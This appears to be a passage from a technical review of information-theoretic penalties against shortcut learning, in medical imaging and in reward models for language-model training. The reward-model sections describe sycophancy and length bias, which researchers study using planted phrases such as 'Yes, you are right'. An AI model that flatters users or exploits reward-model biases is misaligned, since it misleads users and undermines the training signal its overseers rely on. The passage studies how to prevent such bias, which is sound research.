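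Hu and Chen learn two representations, R for the label and R_B for the bias variable. Their proposition is that if I(M;B|Y) > 0, then enforcing I(R;R_B|Y) = 0 makes R lose information about M or makes R_B lose information about B. A short argument gives the same result. If R determined M and R_B determined B, the two representations would share at least as much information as M and B do:

I(R;R_B|Y) ≥ I(M;B|Y) > 0

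which contradicts the constraint. With the usual penalty on I(R;B|Y), B itself takes the place of R_B and cannot lose anything, so the loss must fall on R.

Losing the subtype doesn't have to reduce accuracy, because R = Y satisfies the constraint and classifies perfectly. But a network that has to hide the subtypes may become unable to tell similar classes apart, which seems to have happened on some datasets in Hu and Chen's experiments. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first three datasets have correlations that Hu and Chen built in and then reversed for the test. The last two have natural correlations and are tested on new people or new operating conditions.

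| Dataset | No penalty | Penalty given the label | Penalty given discovered subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, odd or even | 79.2 | 58.5 | 85.2 |
| Coloured clothing, sporty or chic | 77.8 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| Dogs, working or pet | 55.6 | 53.0 | 68.3 |
| Human activity (UCI-HAR) | 71.2 | 71.4 | 86.2 |
| Machine faults | 72.7 | 78.8 | 90.7 |

Conditioning on the label lowered performance by 16 to 21 points on the coloured digits and clothing, made no difference on the activity data, and helped on the machine-fault data. Strong hidden correlations can therefore make the usual penalty harmful, though these results do not show that such correlations are common.

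The remedy is to penalise I(R;B|M) instead. The subtypes are unlabelled, so Hu and Chen's method, CoDID, alternates between clustering the representations within each class and training with the penalty conditioned on the cluster. A cluster that mixes two subtypes recreates the original problem and can make the next clustering worse. To prevent this, CoDID learns weights for the shuffled pairs it uses to estimate dependence. It takes a trial step on the penalty, checks how well the new representation still predicts the label and reconstructs the input, and adjusts the weights accordingly. If the weights suggest that a cluster contains two subtypes, CoDID splits it.

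This coordination seems to be necessary. On the coloured digits, clustering once gave 79.0% and repeated clustering without coordination gave 76.5%, neither better than training without a penalty. But good clusters cannot fully explain CoDID's results, because on the dogs it identified the breed only 26% of the time and accuracy still rose by 13 points. Its reconstruction loss and other additions may also contribute.

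Finer conditioning also lowers the upper limit on the penalty. In the example above, H(B|Y) is 1 bit but H(B|M) is 0.469 bits. If every image were its own cluster, the penalty would be zero.

### Wrong or missing bias labels

Random errors in the recorded B weaken the penalty. If 10% of the colours in the two-colour digits were recorded wrongly at random, the penalty's largest possible value would fall from 0.469 to 0.211 bits, although zero would still mean independence from the true colour. Errors that depend on the image are worse, because the penalty then acts on whatever features correlate with the errors. Without a recorded B, Yi and colleagues replace CSV with an upper bound, the difference between the highest and lowest individual loss in each class. The results, in the last column of their table, are 3 to 15 points below those with B recorded. Seo and colleagues instead change a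 random 10% or 20% of the class labels in each batch, reasoning that this noise weakens spurious correlations more than real ones. For hair colour, this raised worst-group accuracy from 53.2% to 66.9%, close to the 67.4% their penalty reached with gender recorded, but it left more information about gender in the features (0.286 against 0.111). A recorded B can also be just one of several shortcuts. Xu and colleagues prove that if several features each predict the event perfectly in training, making the network ignore all but one of them still leaves it a complete shortcut.

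## Medical images and reward models, 2024 to 2026

Researchers in medical imaging and language model training now regularly use dependence penalties. An imaging network may identify the hospital, the scanner or the patient's sex instead of the disease, and a reward model may score an answer by its length or tone instead of its quality. Most of the penalties in both fields are unconditional, although the correlations that researchers plant in their experiments usually require conditioning on the label.

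### Chest X-rays and retinal scans

Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, compared three penalties on two datasets. In Morpho-MNIST, a version of MNIST with altered handwriting, Y is whether the digit is low (0–4) or high (5–9), and B is whether its strokes are thin or thick. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, Y is pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and B is the patient's sex. They selected the training images so that Y and B matched in 95% of them. The X-ray training set had 10,400 images each of healthy women and of men with effusion, but only 546 each of healthy men and of women with effusion.

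Müller and colleagues' network reduces each image to four numbers, two for predicting Y (R) and two for predicting B (R_B). Two of the three penalties act on the dependence between R and R_B. One measures it with distance correlation, which has a closed form, and the other with MINE, a neural estimator of mutual information like the one Ragonesi and colleagues used. The third penalty uses an adversary with gradient reversal, which is trained to predict B from all four numbers. Müller and colleagues also tried rebalancing without any penalty, by repeating images from the rare combinations about 19 times as often as the others.

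The table gives accuracy for the digits and AUC (times 100) for the X-rays. Leakage is how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier predicts B from the features used to predict Y, on images where guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Digits, as in training | Digits, reversed | Digits, leakage | X-rays, as in training | X-rays, reversed | X-rays, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
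| Ordinary training | 98.2 | 79.3 | 69.8 | 98.5 | 45.8 | 76.5 |
| Rebalancing | – | 88.4 | 70.6 | – | 79.8 | 64.0 |
| Distance correlation | 98.4 | 87.1 | 57.8 | 98.3 | 53.4 | 75.7 |
| Adversary | 97.6 | 89.7 | 55.3 | 95.5 | 67.4 | 67.6 |
| MINE | 93.5 | 94.2 | 48.9 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 56.4 |

The adversary beat distance correlation on both datasets, and MINE beat the adversary. On the X-rays, rebalancing also beat the adversary, by 12 points.

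Training with MINE is also a minimax game, so its lead over gradient reversal is not evidence against minimax training. MINE's inner network received many updates for each encoder update, whereas gradient reversal updates the adversary and encoder together. The extra training may explain much of the lead, but the comparison did not test this by giving the adversary the same number of updates.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) combined each penalty with rebalancing and added a third dataset of retinal scans, where Y is drusen (deposits under the retina) and B is an artificial noise pattern. The table gives AUC (times 100) under the reversed correlation, and then leakage.

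| Method | Digits | Leakage | X-rays | Leakage | Retina | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 | 80 | 46 | 85 | 74 | 84 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 84 | 67 | 90 | 80 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 64 | 49 | 76 | 88 | 77 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 98 | 52 | 85 | 54 | 98 | 55 |
| Adversary | 96 | 59 | 64 | 69 | 93 | 76 |
| Adversary, rebalanced | 96 | 55 | 72 | 61 | 92 | 65 |
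| MINE | 98 | 48 | 85 | 52 | 97 | 53 |
| MINE, rebalanced | 97 | 52 | 84 | 50 | 97 | 54 |
| Kernel distance (MMD) | 91 | 72 | 49 | 82 | 82 | 88 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 97 | 98 | 77 | 60 | 93 | 96 |

Rebalancing alone produced almost all of the improvement on the digits and X-rays, and two thirds of it on the retinal scans. But it left much information about B in the features, and on the digits it left even more than ordinary training did. Rebalancing may be enough for someone who only needs correct diagnoses under this kind of shift, but it is not enough for someone who wants to pass the features on to others.

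Without rebalancing, the adversary again beat distance correlation on every dataset. With rebalancing, distance correlation had higher AUC and lower leakage than the adversary on all three. It also converged in 3, 3 and 10 minutes, compared with 501, 52 and 76 minutes for MINE without rebalancing.

A likely reason rebalancing helped distance correlation so much is that none of these penalties conditions on the label. If Y and B match in 95% of images, the ideal solution, R = Y and R_B = B, still has a mutual information of 0.714 bits, so the penalty works against it. Rebalancing makes Y and B independent in the training data, so the same solution has no penalty, as in Puli and colleagues' weighted data. An unconditional penalty can still help on correlated data, because adding B to R would raise the mutual information to 1 bit. This may be how MINE succeeded without rebalancing. A penalty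 conditional on Y would test this explanation, but neither comparison includes one.

Müller and Berens applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel distance between two distributions, to the distributions of R and R_B. This distance is zero whenever the two distributions are the same, even if R_B is an exact copy of R, so minimising it does not make R and R_B independent. This is a simpler explanation of the MMD results than their suggestion that kernel measures are sensitive to how the features are distributed. The results are therefore weak evidence about kernel methods, and HSIC would have been a fairer test.

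The benefit of all these methods depended on the strength of the correlation. On the digits, they did not help substantially until Y and B matched in more than 85% of the training images. At 98%, the best methods beat ordinary training by 25 to 30 points on the digits and by 40 to 50 on the retinal scans. The adversary worked less well when correlations were strong. Without rebalancing, its results on the X-rays got worse above 90%, and on the retinal scans it was competitive at 95% but not at 98%. Correlations this strong occur in practice. Müller and Berens cite a COVID-19 dataset in which almost all the positive X-rays came from a single source.

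Neither comparison reports training accuracy, so it is unclear whether the penalties still provided a training signal. Both kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss, which works like early stopping. The rebalanced X-ray network in the 2026 benchmark converged after only two passes through the data. A network trained for much longer could memorise the rare images, and rebalancing might then stop helping. The leakage test uses a fresh classifier, which most studies do not, but the classifier is given only the network's final two or four numbers. Earlier layers could contain much more information about B.

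### What a reward model should ignore

A reward model gives each answer a score r. For a pair of answers, the model's probability for the preference that a person expressed is

P(preferred answer wins) = σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), and the training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Besides favouring length, such a model can favour sycophancy, which means telling users that they are right when they are not.

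The right independence condition is harder to choose for reward models than for digits. People read both answers before they choose, so the text causes the label. In that case, Veitch and colleagues' analysis calls for R ⊥ B if the correlation comes from a common cause. But in most tests of sycophancy, researchers add a phrase more often to the preferred answer. The phrase then depends only on the label, so a measure of quality satisfies R ⊥ B | Y but not R ⊥ B.

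Length fits neither case well. An extra correct step makes an answer longer and better, so removing all information about length also removes some information about quality.

### Penalising the difference between two answers

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, avoid predicting a continuous length. Their B is 1 if the preferred answer is the longer one and 0 otherwise. For each pair they subtract the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's, and call the result Δ. A small classifier q learns to predict B from Δ, and the penalty is an estimate of mutual information called CLUB:

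E_real[log q(B|Δ)] − E_shuffled[log q(B|Δ)]

The second average pairs each Δ with values of B from other examples. (The printed loss has the opposite sign, which would increase the information. Since the measured bias fell, this is probably a slip in the text.)

Li and colleagues describe their goal as unconditional independence between the model's preference and B, but in practice their penalty is conditional on the label because they always put the preferred answer first. Suppose each pair were instead ordered at random, with Y recording which answer won. The difference in features, R, would be Δ when the first answer won and −Δ when the second won, and B would also be reversed in the second case. Reversing both doesn't change their mutual information, so I(Δ;B) for pairs with the preferred answer first equals I(R;B|Y) for randomly ordered pairs.

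CLUB is guaranteed to be an upper bound on mutual information when q gives the true probabilities, but not when q is a poor approximation. For example, if q ignores Δ, the two averages are equal and the estimate is zero whatever Δ contains. The encoder can therefore benefit from a weak classifier, just as it can from a weak adversary. Also, when length is reduced to a yes-or-no variable, features could satisfy the constraint and still record how much two answers differ in length, as long as they don't record which is longer.

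Li and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B on about 80,000 preference pairs. On a separate benchmark, RM-Bench, the correlation between score and length was 0.533 after ordinary training and 0.468 with the penalty. In a linear fit, length explains 22% of the variance in scores with the penalty and 28% without it, so most of the dependence remained. The source of this dependence is unclear, since the preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones.

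A stronger penalty can reduce accuracy when the feature it removes partly reflects quality. Raising the penalty weight λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 47.9% to 64.4%, but lowered it from 88.9% to 74.9% on the easy pairs, where simple cues usually point to the right answer. Overall accuracy rose by less than a point on RM-Bench and dropped considerably on RewardBench, another benchmark.

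They then used the reward models with λ = 1 to train language models. This training raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on nine benchmarks from 62.8% to 66.2%, compared with 63.9% for the best alternative method. About three quarters of the 3.4-point gain came from TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Answers to open-ended questions became shorter, averaging 679 tokens instead of 754.

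To study sycophancy, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to the start of some training answers. In one version, they modified 40% of the data and gave the phrase to the preferred answer 70% of the time. When they added the phrase only to the worse answers in the test data, the ordinary reward model chose the better answer 82.6% of the time and their model 88.6%. Penalising length as well reduced their model's accuracy to 84.4%, which removed most of the gain. In a version that modified 80% of the data, the length penalty lowered accuracy by only about a point.

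### Separating the features before training the reward model

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, first learn features of the text and then train a reward model on some of them. They assume that a text comes from two kinds of hidden variables, those that depend on B and those that do not. An autoencoder compresses the text into two sets of features, one for each kind of variable, and reconstructs the text from them. HSIC penalises dependence between B and R, the set that the reward model will use. The condition is unconditional independence, R ⊥ B.

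Their first theorem states that R can recover the whole bias-free part of the text, up to an invertible transformation. The theorem assumes that B has at least two values and that the probability of any event involving the spurious variables changes with B. If R depended on a spurious variable, some range of values of R would correspond to an event whose probability changes with B. This is impossible because R has the same distribution for every value of B.

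The guarantee depends on defining "bias-free" variables as those that are independent of B in the data. In the sycophancy experiment, people ask a question and suggest an answer, and the phrase "Yes, you are right" appears mostly in correct replies. If right and wrong suggestions are equally common, 80% of the training replies with the phrase are correct, so correctness is not independent of the phrase. An exact solution would have to discard some of the information the reward model needs, for the same reason that plain independence penalised R = Y on the coloured digits.

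The method still did better than the alternatives. Ng and colleagues varied how often the phrase appeared with correct replies in the test data and recorded the worst accuracy. It was 63% for their method and 47% for an ordinary reward model on the same pre-trained features. In a second experiment, positive training reviews of shoes mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The worst accuracy was 60% with their method and 31% without it. Random scores gave 49% in both experiments, so the method mostly prevented failure under the shift but did not produce very accurate reward models. The experiments did not test correlations with length.

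A second theorem covers cases where B is unrecorded. It shows that a method can use ratings from several people to recover the variables they all rely on, provided their preferences differ enough. These shared variables are free of bias only if no spurious variable influences everyone. If all the raters liked longer answers, the method would treat length as a genuine preference. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a recorded B.

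### An adversary that predicts the preference

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also divides the features in two but does not need B. Its method, CausalRM, computes 128 "causal" features, which determine the score, and 512 "non-causal" ones. A linear adversary learns to use the non-causal features to predict which answer people preferred, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to make it fail. Another term requires the two sets together to reconstruct the language model's original features. Two further penalties limit how much information each set can hold.

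The adversary therefore encourages the non-causal features to be independent of the label, without conditioning on anything. It does not directly remove length or flattery from the features that determine the score. If length predicts preference in the training data, the adversary pushes it out of the non-causal features, and the reconstruction term then encourages the model to encode it in the causal features. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal features are recoverable under certain conditions, but they assume that the learned features have the same distribution in every environment. Their training uses no environment labels and has no term that enforces this assumption.

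The results are better than expected from this argument. Yang and colleagues grouped the preferred solutions to mathematics problems by length and averaged the scores in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.13 without the adversary, and 0.14 with a single set of features. The other reward models mostly favoured shorter answers in this test, so length bias is not always a preference for longer answers. CausalRM also ranked 70.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary reward model. On problems from other sources, the figures were 85.6% and 83.0%.

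A separate test replaced the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one, to check that CausalRM had not simply become less sensitive to everything. CausalRM gave the altered solution a lower score in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model. This is good evidence that CausalRM's scores depend more on correctness, though it doesn't show why.

In the sycophancy experiment, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" was added to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, 30% of both kinds had it. The ordinary reward model's accuracy was 59.2%, 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data, while CausalRM's was 70.6%, a drop of 1.7 points. Removing the adversary lowered CausalRM's accuracy to 67.3%, while removing the two limits on information lowered it to 46.0%, so the limits mattered far more than the adversary.

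### Matching the scores across groups

In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), Chaoqi Wang and colleagues propose a penalty based on MMD. According to Yang and colleagues, the user specifies the spurious variable, for example by dividing answers into groups by length. Matching the distributions across these groups enforces R ⊥ B, or R ⊥ B | Y if done separately for preferred and rejected answers. Li and colleagues instead describe the penalty as a distance between preferred and rejected answers, and object that it can make their scores converge. That objection would apply to a penalty on the distance between preferred and rejected answers, but not to one that compares groups by length.

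In other groups' tests, this method did better than ordinary training but worse than the groups' own methods. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 across lengths, and its accuracy was 69.3% on mathematics and 67.1% with the planted phrase. In Ng and colleagues' experiments, its worst accuracy was 54% for sycophancy and 34% for the shoe reviews. Li and colleagues left it out of their comparison because the code was not public, so the other two groups may have tested their own implementations. Authors also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

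None of these experiments trained a fresh classifier to recover length or the planted phrase from the features, so although scores became less sensitive to B, the features may still contain it. There are also no figures for accuracy on the training pairs. Yang and colleagues trained for a single pass and ranked only about 70% of new pairs correctly, so a near-perfect fit seems unlikely there, but it could become a problem with longer training. In all three sycophancy experiments, the researchers knew which answers contained the planted phrase. Real flattery has no fixed wording, so someone would have to infer B from the text.

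### Adding ties instead of a penalty

Tie training changes the data instead. It adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in B, and labels them as ties. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss on such a pair is

−½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d)

which is lowest at d = 0. This penalises the effect of B on the score directly, and no classifier has to predict B. The signal also survives when the model fits all its ordinary pairs with near certainty, because confidence on those pairs does not reduce the loss on the ties. At d = 2, for example, the slope of the tie loss is 0.38. A model could still memorise the tied pairs and go on using B elsewhere.

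Ties would be easy to make in Li and colleagues' experiment on formatting. They added pairs of answers that were identical except that one was in bold type, and labelled the bold one as better. A reward model trained on this data preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time with ordinary training and 51.2% of the time with their penalty. Deleting the biased pairs worked equally well, at 49.0%, but accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench was 4 to 8 points lower than with ordinary training. This loss is surprisingly large, since the added pairs for bold type and lists together made up only about 2% of the data.

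Keeping the biased pairs and adding an equal number of ties would put the lowest loss on the combined set at a 75% preference for bold. With nine ties for every biased pair, that preference would fall to 55%. Ties therefore weaken a bias, but they come close to removing it only when they greatly outnumber the biased pairs.

Tied pairs are also harder to make for length than for formatting. A longer answer of equal quality usually contains padding, so a model trained on such pairs may learn only that padding is worthless. If the longer answer is slightly better, the tie label trains the model to ignore a real quality difference, as too strong a penalty also does.
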